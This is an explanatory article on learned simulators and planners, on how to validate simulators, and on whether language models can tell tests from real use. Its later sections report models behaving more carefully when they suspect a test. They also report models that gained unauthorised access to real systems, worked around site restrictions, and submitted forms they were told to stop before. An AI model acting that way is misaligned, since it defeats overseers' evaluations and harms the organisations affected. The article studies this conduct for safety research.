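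Search also favours unfamiliar plans, because the model's errors there tend to be larger. Suppose 90 of the 100 worthless plans stay close to the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other 10 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. One of the 10 unfamiliar plans will score highest about 98% of the time. For the drone, an unfamiliar plan might be to cut the motors two metres above the pad. If no training flight did this, the model may predict a quick, soft landing, and a planner that rewards speed will choose that plan.

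Researchers call this model exploitation. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it by training policies for simulated walking robots inside a learned model with no safeguard. At first the policies improved in the original simulator, which served as the real task, and did about as well as those from some earlier offline methods. After a few hundred more rounds of optimisation, performance fell quickly on three of the four robots.

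### How errors compound

The model uses its prediction for one step as the starting point for the next. Suppose each prediction adds 1 cm of error, and the robot's dynamics multiply existing error by a factor L at every step. After H steps the error is 1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1) cm.

| Factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the system corrects itself) | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
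| 1.1 (the system is unstable) | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

A model with the same accuracy per step can therefore be adequate for a stable machine and useless for an unstable one.

Small errors also have a large effect on guarantees about total reward. Let α be the largest difference between the model and reality in the probability of any one-step outcome, and let rewards lie between −R and R. Kidambi and colleagues bound the resulting error in a policy's total reward by

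2γRα / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other reflects how much future reward each error can affect. With γ = 0.99, total reward must lie between −100R and 100R. A one-step error of 0.1% can then make the total wrong by about 20R, and an error of 1% can make it wrong by about 198R, nearly the whole range. These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel.

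Short tests can pick the wrong model for long plans. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) measured how errors grew in models of a four-legged robot, on a scale where always predicting the average state would give an error of about 1. Over 32 steps, a model trained on 8-step imagined runs, or rollouts, had an error of 0.274, compared with 0.314 for one trained on 32-step rollouts. Over 160 steps, the model trained on 8-step rollouts did worse, with an error of 0.458 compared with 0.429. In one example, it predicted that the robot would have collapsed by step 96, when the recorded robot was still walking.

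### Planning over an ensemble

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs each candidate plan through several separately trained models. Each model predicts a range of next states, and PETS samples from that range at every step. It scores each plan by its average reward over many simulated runs.

Averaging reduces errors that the models do not share. With five models and fully independent errors, the highest-rated of the 100 worthless plans would be rated about 1.1 instead of 2.5. But if half the variance of each model's error is common to all five, the rating falls only to 1.9, and even an unlimited number of models would leave it at 1.8.

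Averaging the ratings of several models also hides how much they disagree. Suppose two models rate plan A at 9 and 11, and plan B at 8 and 20. The averages are 10 and 14, so a planner that uses only averages picks B, even though the models disagree widely about it.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The standard deviation of the two ratings is 1 for plan A and 6 for plan B. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, A scores 10 − 1 = 9 and B scores 14 − 6 = 8, so A wins. If it subtracted less than 0.8 of a standard deviation, B would still win.

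Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply such a penalty at every step, replacing the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. They show that, under one condition, a policy's penalised score in the model is never higher than its real return, meaning its expected total of discounted rewards. The argument has four steps:

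1. Let V(s) be the return that the policy would really collect from state s onwards. Define G(s, a) as the average of V over the next states that the model predicts, minus its average over the next states that really follow. G is positive when the model is too optimistic about where an action leads.
2. Imagine a run that follows the model for some steps and reality afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected return by that step's G, suitably discounted. Moving it all the way from the start to the end turns the real return into the model's return, so the gap between them is the discounted sum of G along the imagined path.
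3. V can't be larger than R/(1 − γ) or smaller than −R/(1 − γ). The size of G is therefore at most R/(1 − γ) times d, where d adds up the differences between the model's probability and the real probability for every possible next state.
4. If u is at least d for every state and action, then subtracting λu with λ = γR/(1 − γ) removes at least as much reward as the model's optimism could have added.

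The penalty this proof requires is severe. If R = 1 and γ = 0.9, then λ = 9. Suppose the model predicts a 95% chance of a successful landing and the true chance is 90%. Then d is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and the penalty is at least 0.9, almost the largest reward available in one step. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ.

The bound also limits how much return can be lost through caution. The learned policy's real return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the uncertainty that the other policy would accumulate in the model. A policy that resembles the recorded behaviour accumulates little uncertainty, so the learned policy should perform at least about as well as the recorded behaviour. It may still move into situations unlike those in the recorded data when the gain outweighs the penalty.

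Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on twelve sets of recordings from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. MOPO averaged 37, while MBPO, the method it builds on, averaged 24 without the penalty. MOPO scored higher on eleven of the twelve sets. On the remaining set, recordings of a one-legged hopper, MOPO scored 24 and MBPO scored 56, while imitating the recordings scored 112.

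Another test required behaviour that the recordings did not contain. A four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, but the data came from robots rewarded for running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, more than the best recorded run (2,312), while the version without a penalty scored 14. So a penalty can discourage behaviour outside the data and also make it safer to try.

### Treating unknown regions as failure

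MOReL, a method by Kidambi and colleagues, classifies every combination of state and action as known or unknown. It trains four models and labels a combination unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the planner's version of the world, an unknown combination leads to a state called HALT, which the robot can never leave and where it receives a fixed penalty at every step.

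Suppose a route earns the drone 1 point per step for 20 steps, but its fifth step is over an unfamiliar roof. With a penalty of 3 for that step, MOPO scores the route at 17. MOReL counts 5 points up to the roof and, if each step in HALT scores −1, subtracts 15 for the remaining steps, giving −10. If a familiar detour scores 14, MOPO's policy crosses the roof and MOReL's takes the detour. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few risks and return to familiar ground.

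*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a variant that ends an imagined run when it enters an unknown region, giving no further reward instead of a large penalty. This deters the planner only if continuing would earn a positive reward. If a drone loses a point for every second in the air, the planner could prefer to fly to a roof in an unknown region, because ending the run there stops the losses.

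Kidambi and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy's score in this pessimistic world can exceed its real return. The limit depends on the model's error in the known region and any error in the assumed starting states. In their tests, the score never exceeded the real return by much, and performance improved steadily where planning without safeguards had collapsed. MOReL averaged 64 on D4RL, against 37 for MOPO. It scored higher on all eight datasets for the hopper and a two-legged walker, but lower on all four for HalfCheetah, a running robot. The two methods also train their policies differently, so this comparison does not show whether a hard cut-off is better than a soft penalty.

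Caution cannot make up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced recordings of a partly trained policy with the same amount of random behaviour, the walker's score fell from 3,709 to 1,290. They also proved that, in the worst case, every offline method loses reward if the best policy has to enter situations that the recordings don't cover.

### Cutting imagined runs short

Uncertainty can also be used to set how far ahead a model predicts. Zymla and colleagues did this while training the world model itself. Five prediction heads on a shared network forecast the robot's next states, and a rollout stopped once their predictions differed by more than a threshold, with a minimum of 4 steps and a maximum of 32. Rollouts were short at first and grew longer as the predictions came into agreement. This method matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step training with 72% fewer rollout steps.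 At the end of training, its error over 160 steps was 0.389, lower than that of either model trained with fixed-length rollouts.

A control experiment weakens the case for checking uncertainty throughout training. Zymla and colleagues recorded how rollout lengths changed during training, then trained new models on the same schedule with the uncertainty check switched off. The results were equally accurate. The benefit came from starting with short rollouts and gradually lengthening them, and the uncertainty estimate was useful because it found a good schedule without manual tuning.

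The researchers then trained walking policies inside the finished model, using MOPO's penalty at several strengths. Without a penalty, the policies earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty lowered the imagined reward and narrowed the gap between it and the reward in a physics simulator. The comparison involved no physical robot. A narrower gap makes the planner's forecast more trustworthy, but it doesn't by itself mean that the robot walks better.

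### The case against pessimism

A planner that assumes the worst can reject good plans along with bad ones. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, propose a method with adjustable pessimism. It keeps only the models in an ensemble that predict the lowest future reward, and gives the most weight to the lowest of those predictions. Suppose five models predict values of 12, 10, 8, 4 and 2 for an action. The plain average is 7.2 and the worst case is 2. Keeping the lowest three with one choice of weights gives 3.4, and other settings raise or lower the estimate. Lin and colleagues prove that the result is a cautious estimate of real performance if the true dynamics are among the ensemble's models.

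Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the uncertainty penalty. Their opening example is a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays. The recorded data show that the first machine pays out half the time but include no plays of the second. A planner with a large enough uncertainty penalty plays only the first machine and collects about 50 payouts. Another planner tries the second machine ten times and then settles on the better one. If the second machine pays out 20% of the time, this planner collects about 47 payouts, 3 fewer than the first planner. If it pays out 80% of the time, the planner collects about 80, or 30 more.

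This reasoning assumes that the planner can recover from a bad trial. A drone that tests an icy roof may not get a second attempt. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

One way to apply the idea to robots is to train an ensemble of 100 models and run each imagined flight through just one of them. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to identify the kind of world it is in and adapt. Rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps, far longer than usual in this field.

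Long rollouts can reduce one source of error, even though they may compound others. A short rollout ends with a learned estimate of all later reward, which training tends to make too high. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 250. Long rollouts therefore replace most of the inflated estimate with rewards predicted step by step. Ni and colleagues keep those predictions stable by rescaling the signals inside the network. Without rescaling, the predicted states in one test became unstable after about 10 steps.

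NEUBAY set a new best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but its average was below that of the best cautious method in all four groups of tasks. It did well when the recordings showed poor behaviour or covered a moderate variety of situations. On the 15 datasets with competent but narrow behaviour, it was among the best methods only three times.

Adding a penalty back gave these average scores on the twelve D4RL walking datasets:

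| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |

On average, a mild penalty made almost no difference and a heavy one lowered scores, but individual datasets showed large gains and losses. The right penalty raised the score on one hopper dataset from 54 to 106, while heavy penalties greatly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets. The best strength varied between datasets. Ni and colleagues chose their main settings by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this research, but an engineer with only recorded data could not do that.

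NEUBAY still relies on an uncertainty estimate. It ends a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, then uses the learned guess of future reward for the remaining steps instead of counting the run as a failure. The cut-off has to be high. When Ni and colleagues lowered it so that the most uncertain 10% of the recorded data would trigger a stop, the average score on the same twelve datasets fell from 80 to 23, because the shorter rollouts brought back the inflated guesses.

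### When the planner's guide is out of date

A planner can fail even with a perfect model of the world. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, searches a tree of possible moves, using a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate how good each position is. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained such a planner in a small maze with two walls, each with one gap. They then moved each gap to the opposite end of its wall and gave the planner a correct model of the new maze, but kept its old network.

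Standard AlphaZero failed in these inverted mazes, and larger search budgets barely helped. The network still gave a high value to squares in front of the old gaps. Bumping into a wall carries no penalty in this maze and leaves the agent where it was, so the search lowers that value only through discounting, by 5% per bump. If the square by the closed gap has a value of 0.8 and the correct direction has a value of 0.5, a planned path must include ten bumps before its value falls below that of the correct direction. Go programs that lose to unusual play also show that strong search does not always correct a network's errors.

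Tamassia and Böhmer solved the inverted mazes, even with small budgets, by making three changes:

- The search always follows the path that currently looks best, which makes it look further ahead.
- It keeps the relevant part of its tree after each move instead of starting again.
- It blocks any path that returns to a square it has already visited.

Without the last change, performance fell to about zero at every budget tested. None of the changes uses an uncertainty estimate. They work because the model of the maze is correct, so a deeper search can expose the network's mistakes. If the model still showed the old gaps, a deeper search would only produce longer wrong plans. The mazes were also only 8 by 8 squares and had no randomness. Loops are harder to define for a drone that never returns to exactly the same position.

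### The condition that every penalty shares

In the earlier example, plans A and B had average ratings of 10 and 14. If the models happen to agree more closely about B, so that its spread is 1 instead of 6, B scores 13 against A's 9 and wins. A larger penalty can't prevent this, because both plans have a spread of 1 and their scores fall equally.

All of these penalties therefore need an uncertainty estimate that is large wherever the model is wrong. Yu and colleagues assume this explicitly by requiring u to be at least the model's error for every state and action. Kim and Sreenath, who subtract ensemble uncertainty inside the planner's search, make a similar assumption. The proof for MOReL requires the model to be accurate wherever the detector classifies its input as "known".

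The uncertainty estimates used in practice lack that assurance. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any model in its ensemble outputs for its own prediction, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. MOReL uses disagreement between models, which misses any error they all share. If every model misses a crate because it casts no shadow, the planner would get no penalty for landing on it.

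A planner that penalizes uncertain plans can still choose a badly overrated one, because it searches for the plan with the highest rating. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidate plans are badly overrated, and the uncertainty estimate catches 99% of them. The other ten keep their inflated ratings with almost no penalty, so the planner is likely to choose one of them. An estimate can thus perform very well on average and still fail on the plan that the planner carries out. Engineers need to compare predicted and actual outcomes for the plans that the search selects, which are the most likely to combine a large error with a small reported uncertainty.

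## How can one tell whether a simulation resembles the real case?

Checking predictions against real outcomes requires real flights. Engineers use simulators largely because those flights are slow, costly or dangerous, so they usually have to judge a simulator from a small sample of real data. They can check whether simulated recordings look like real ones, or whether the policies that do well in the simulator also do well outside it.

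### A classifier that tells simulated from real

The drone's engineers can mix simulated and real recordings and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance on recordings held back from training, it has found no difference. If it does better, its output also gives the size of the difference at each point.

Let c(x) be the classifier's probability that recording x is real, and let n_real and n_sim be the numbers of recordings of each kind. For an ideal classifier, Bayes' rule gives

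c(x) = n_real p_real(x) / [n_real p_real(x) + n_sim p_sim(x)]

Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels the denominator, and rearranging gives the density ratio:

p_real(x) / p_sim(x) = (n_sim / n_real) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

If a classifier is trained to distinguish 1,000 real recordings from 9,000 simulated ones, an output of 50% for a recording x means that x is nine times as common in reality as in the simulator. Calculating this ratio is one way to obtain the weights that weighted conformal prediction needs.

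A high ratio for a whole transition could mean that the city puts the drone in different situations, or that the same command has different consequences there. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with a second classifier that sees the state and action but not the outcome. Write odds for c/(1 − c). Because p(s, a, s′) = p(s, a) · p(s′ | s, a), dividing one classifier's odds by the other's leaves only the consequences:

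p_real(s′ | s, a) / p_sim(s′ | s, a) = odds(s, a, s′) / odds(s, a)

Suppose the drone climbs unusually little at full throttle. The first classifier gives a 90% chance that the transition is real, which is odds of 9, and the second gives 60%, which is odds of 1.5. Dividing 9 by 1.5 cancels out the sample sizes and gives 6, so the weak climb is six times as likely in the city as in the simulator, given the same state and command. The engineers should therefore correct the simulated motors.

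Eysenbach and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio to correct the reward during training in the simulator. A transition that is only a tenth as likely in reality lowers the reward by 2.3 points, so the agent learns not to rely on it. Weighting samples by the ratio itself worked poorly in their experiments, and they note that such weights are often numerically unstable. They prove that the corrected policy is close to the best one for the real environment if every transition that can happen in reality is possible in the simulator, and if the best real policy earns about as much in the simulator as in reality.

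The first condition excludes the case that should most worry a drone operator, where something can happen in reality but not in the simulator. If the simulator has no ice, for example, the true ratio for a skid on ice is infinite, and no correction to simulated rewards can teach the drone about skidding.

A classifier also uses any difference it can detect between simulated and real data. If the real camera has a smudge on its lens, the classifier can reach an AUROC of 1 from the smudge alone, even if the simulated physics is excellent. Small samples make this worse. If all 20 real flights took place in one sunny week, the classifier may learn to treat sunshine as a sign of real data.

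Comparing a simulation with a sample of real flights cannot show whether it correctly represents conditions missing from that sample. Suppose a dangerous kind of gust occurs in one flight out of 50. There is a 67% chance that 20 real flights contain none. Even after 20 flights without such a gust, it could still occur in as many as 14% of flights, at the 95% confidence level.

### Two-sample tests

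One can use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. The permutation test is the easiest version to follow. Suppose four simulated climbs measure 50, 51, 52 and 53 cm, and two real ones measure 47 and 48 cm.

1. Compute a statistic that compares the groups. The averages here are 51.5 and 47.5, a difference of 4 cm.
2. Relabel the data in every possible way. Any two of the six climbs could have been the real ones, which gives 15 pairs.
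3. Count how often relabelling gives a difference at least as large. Only the actual pair does, so the p-value is 1/15, or about 7%.

No result could have been clearer, yet it misses the customary 5% threshold because there are so few flights.

Adding simulated flights removes that obstacle, but the test still has little power if real flights are scarce. Suppose real climbs are on average half a standard deviation lower than simulated ones, and the engineers have unlimited simulated data. A standard test at the 5% level then detects the difference 35% of the time with 10 real flights, 61% with 20 and 81% with 32. A test on 10 real flights that finds no difference is therefore poor evidence that the simulator is right.

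Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 independent readings from each source, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations is highly statistically significant, though it may have no effect on landings. Readings from the same flight are not independent, and five hundred consecutive frames may carry little more information about the city than a few would. A test that treats them as independent will find differences too often.

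The choice of statistic also affects which differences a test can detect. A test of averages misses simulated gusts that have the right mean but too little spread. More general tests, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare the similarity of recordings within each group with their similarity across the two groups. These tests can in principle detect any kind of difference, but they generally need more data to detect a specific difference than a test designed for it. The held-out accuracy of the classifier described above can also serve as the statistic.

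### Comparing results across policies

For many purposes, the simulator only has to show which policy is better. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) states the usual measure, where S(π) is the success rate of policy π and the correlation runs over a set of policies:

ρ = Corr(S_real(π), S_sim(π))

Several groups have measured how closely learned video simulators match the real case. These world models generate the camera images a robot would see after each action, and a second model or a person checks the video to decide whether the task succeeded. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that such a simulator preserved the ranking of policies and reproduced arm movements closely, but that realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate.

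Later papers report very high correlations between simulated and real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight general-purpose robot policies in a learned simulator and compared the results with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The correlation was 0.989 for the scores (Pearson) and 0.970 for the ranks (Spearman). The simulated comparison took the equivalent of 100 hours on one H100 chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies from the same leaderboard over 90 matched sessions each and found a Pearson correlation of 0.983. It also reports a mean maximum rank violation of 0.002. This measure is the largest real difference in success between a policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, averaged over all policies. A value this small means that any misranked policies were almost equally good.

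These results make learned simulators a credible way to choose among policies similar to those tested. How well the results apply beyond such policies depends on several details.

A correlation over six or eight policies is imprecise. If the policies were a random sample from a larger population, a correlation of 0.983 over six of them would be compatible with a true value from about 0.85 to 0.998.

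The correlation between simulated and real success rates also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose the simulator's success rates have errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected correlation is 25 / √(25² + 5²), or 0.98. If the engineers then use the same simulator to choose among finalists whose real rates have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the expected correlation falls to 0.71.

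Correlation also does not detect errors that affect all policies in a regular way. If three policies succeed 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in the simulator and 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the average sim-to-real gap is 40 points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in the simulator than in reality. Such an overestimate is acceptable for picking the best candidate but not for deciding whether it is safe enough to fly. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise finds the rankings useful even where predicted and real success rates differ.

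The set-ups differ in how hard they test the simulator. *Interactive World Simulator* drew its 20 starting positions per task from the simulator's training distribution, so it did not test unfamiliar starts. In *RoboWorld*, each policy chose its next action based on the generated image, so errors could build up as the policy reacted to them. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* gave its simulator the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, which tests whether the simulator predicts their outcome. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953, but this was with results from another simulator, and the policies were all stages in the training of a single policy.

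Engineers also need real trials for every policy in the comparison. With 20 trials each, two policies that truly succeed 50% and 60% of the time will be ranked in the wrong order about a fifth of the time. A good past correlation may not hold for the next policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the model, as the planners described earlier do.

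### Varying the simulator until it covers reality

Engineers who can't make a simulator match reality can vary its settings instead. In domain randomization, they randomly draw the parcel weight, motor strength, wind and other settings for each simulated flight from chosen ranges, and train one policy on all the flights. They hope the real city will fall within those ranges. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this method as often effective but sensitive to which factors engineers vary and which distributions they draw from.

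Coverage is hard to achieve because every factor's range must contain the true value. If the engineers vary ten factors, and each range has an independent 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%.

Wider randomization ranges can also make a policy more cautious than necessary. A drone flying at 6 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop. If its policy was also trained on drones that brake at only 2 m/s², and has no way to distinguish between them, it has to start braking 9 m before every obstacle to be safe. Randomization can also make faults harder to detect. If training flights varied the size of every movement by 20%, a detector trained on them should treat a 15% change, the mildest dynamics fault in the lunar lander benchmark, as normal.

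Adapting from recent experience avoids some of this caution. In system identification, engineers use recorded data to tune the simulator's parameters. The online version estimates them while the machine is running and adjusts the policy to match. After a few test brakes at about 8 m/s², the drone would no longer need to leave 9 m. A policy with a memory, like the one trained on 100 models, can adapt without explicitly estimating the parameters. Eysenbach and colleagues note that these approaches typically need either a model of the environment or a hand-specified distribution of possible dynamics.

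That distribution determines which causes the estimator can infer. Suppose the simulator varied the drone's total mass from 1.5 to 2.5 kg but never the battery. The motors should produce 30 newtons of thrust, but with an old battery they produce 24. The drone weighs 2 kg, so its thrust per kilogram is 12 newtons. Because the estimator's thrust value is fixed at 30 newtons, it infers a mass of 30/12, or 2.5 kg. This is wrong, but it lies inside the training range and predicts the next climb correctly, so a detector based on prediction error would not raise an alarm. A battery weakens during a flight while a parcel's weight stays the same, so the drone may later plan a trip home that it doesn't have the power to complete.

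Some factors missing from a simulator are easier to notice because no combination of the factors it varies can reproduce their effects. For example, a broken propeller that makes the drone spin would leave a large prediction error for any estimate of the drone's mass. That error would show that the simulator was inadequate, but not how to fly with a broken propeller.

### Weather models and storms they never saw

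AI weather models are learned simulators of the atmosphere, and they allow an unusually clean test of how a missing factor affects a simulation. Researchers can remove extreme events from the training data and then compare the forecasts with extreme storms that really happened.

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet with and without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, then tested them on Category 5 storms. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), the version trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, and Sun and colleagues concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker events.

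All versions of the model were about equally accurate for global weather, so an ordinary average score would not have revealed the gap. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A factor missing from one region is therefore less of a problem than one missing everywhere. Similarly, training in strong crosswinds over one district might prepare the drone for crosswinds over another, but training only in light winds might not.

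Newer models do better on strong storms, but they had strong cyclones in their training data, so their results don't contradict the deletion experiment. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, which each predict a range of outcomes, on 178 tropical cyclones. On a score that rewards accurate probabilities, the two operational models improved on a leading physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe.

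*Generated storm lifecycles* offers a more direct counterexample. Its model, StormGen, produces artificial rainstorms. Trained without the longest and most intense storms, it still generated many in the excluded region, extending towards the most extreme of those withheld. But its task was to produce plausible storms in general, not to predict what particular storms would do, as FourCastNet had to. A generator like StormGen could help engineers widen a simulator's range if they can check the physics of its output.

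### Can a language model tell a test from real use?

Developers also test language models in artificial settings before release, and they can ask the model itself whether its situation is artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each one, the model answered up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test. The score was the share of answers that said "test".

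The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, scoring 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.87 for Google and 0.89 for Anthropic. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

The main source for a human baseline is *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, which tested how well nine models could tell evaluations from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, and people reached 0.92. On transcripts that show a model using tools to carry out a task, the best of the nine reached 0.95. The 0.89 in *EvalDetectBench* comes from different transcripts and has no human comparison, so we can't use it to judge whether models have caught up with people.

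A language model asked whether a transcript is real may, like any domain classifier, rely on irrelevant differences. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had each of six models judge real-use transcripts written by all six. Which model had written the transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, although every transcript was equally real. Every judge rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with another model did not remove the effect. Public transcripts are also unlikely to match the traffic any one company receives.

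The wording of the question can reverse the answer. On two benchmarks of realistic coding and professional work, GPT-5.4 gave scores of 0.00 to 0.05 when asked about the motive for the exchange and above 0.89 when asked about its origin. Choosing questions for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with using a fixed set. The researchers treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, but this assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

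### What system cards report

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, count how often a model says, unprompted, that it suspects a test. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explains that the model showed clear awareness of being tested in all three of the suite's scenarios, and that the company did not trust the suite to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

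The 2026 cards describe a continuing problem of uncertain size. Upstox, a broker's news site, reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected a test. But the company judged that this was not hiding important problems. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that the model made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and changes in how the model phrased them, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again describes the rates as significant.

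The number of times a model says it suspects a test can rise because its phrasing changes, and a low count doesn't rule out that the model recognized the test. *EvalDetectBench* cites work in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but their behavior didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of being tested.

### Why recognition weakens the test

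Let h_test be the rate of harmful actions when a model takes its situation for a test, and h_real the rate when it takes it for real. If it takes a share q of test runs and a share q′ of real uses for tests, then

rate measured in testing = q · h_test + (1 − q) · h_real

rate in real use = q′ · h_test + (1 − q′) · h_real

Here are three invented models with q = 0.9 and q′ = 0.1.

| Model | h_test | h_real | Measured in testing | In real use |
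|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same either way | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| More careful in apparent tests | 0.10% | 2.10% | 0.30% | 1.90% |
| Less careful in apparent tests | 0.33% | 0.03% | 0.30% | 0.06% |

The test gives the same result for all three, while their rates in real use differ by a factor of about 30. If the model could not tell the test from real use, q would equal q′ and the test result would carry over whatever the other values were, as long as the test tasks were otherwise representative. A model that recognises the test can behave differently in it, though it may not, and more test runs of the same kind will not reveal whether it does.

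Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a benchmark is alongside its results. Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) asks a model for the probability that a partial transcript comes from real use, then uses that score to select material. The model is told to give at least seven decimal places and to avoid habitual answers such as 0.5 and 0.9. The extra digits can help rank transcripts, but they don't make the probability calibrated.

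### Taking the real world for a simulation

A system that mistakes a real case for a simulation can do harm directly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during exercises covered by a July review of past runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

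In September 2026, Anthropic revised that explanation after measuring how two of the models judged the evidence. It showed separate copies of each model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the preceding context, and compared their answers with what the original model had written during the run.

| Model | Judged real when shown singly | Judged real during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
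| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

During its run, Mythos 5 described 72% of the outputs as simulated and did not address the question for the other 27%. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the research model was deliberating about the question, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. Its rate is higher partly because its figures cover only that period. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, made a different mistake by assuming that its target, which it recognised as a real company, was part of the exercise.

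Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning. Some of it may instead arise because the copies that saw single outputs had not read the statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic also suggests that training mostly in simulated environments may bias models towards concluding that they are in one. Such a strong starting assumption can outweigh a single clue. If a model starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, an observation ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation raises the probability that the internet is real to only 9%. But a second independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 50%, and a third to 91%. A reasonable starting assumption therefore can't easily explain why Mythos 5 held to its conclusion through hundreds of observations, unless it expected a good simulation to produce nearly all of them.

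Anthropic's report of October 9, 2026 describes unintended actions on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company characterises most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Two cases come closer to confusing practice with reality. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to stop before the final submission, submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. It misjudged what a click would do, which does not require a mistaken belief that the website was simulated.

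## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Claude Mythos 5's mistake about real systems suggests that a model's written output can omit information the model can use. This matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a model's answer.

Suppose the drone's operator asks a language model how long the battery takes to charge and gets the answer "90 minutes". Four signals could help the operator judge whether the answer is wrong.

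| Signal | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probabilities behind the output, which some companies do not provide | How strongly the model favours this wording |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same question and a way to match them | How often the model would give the same answer again |
| Verbal confidence | Only the model's text | The number the model writes about its own answer |
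| Internal probe | The model's internal activity, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong | How closely the activity resembles what accompanied right answers |

### From wording to meaning

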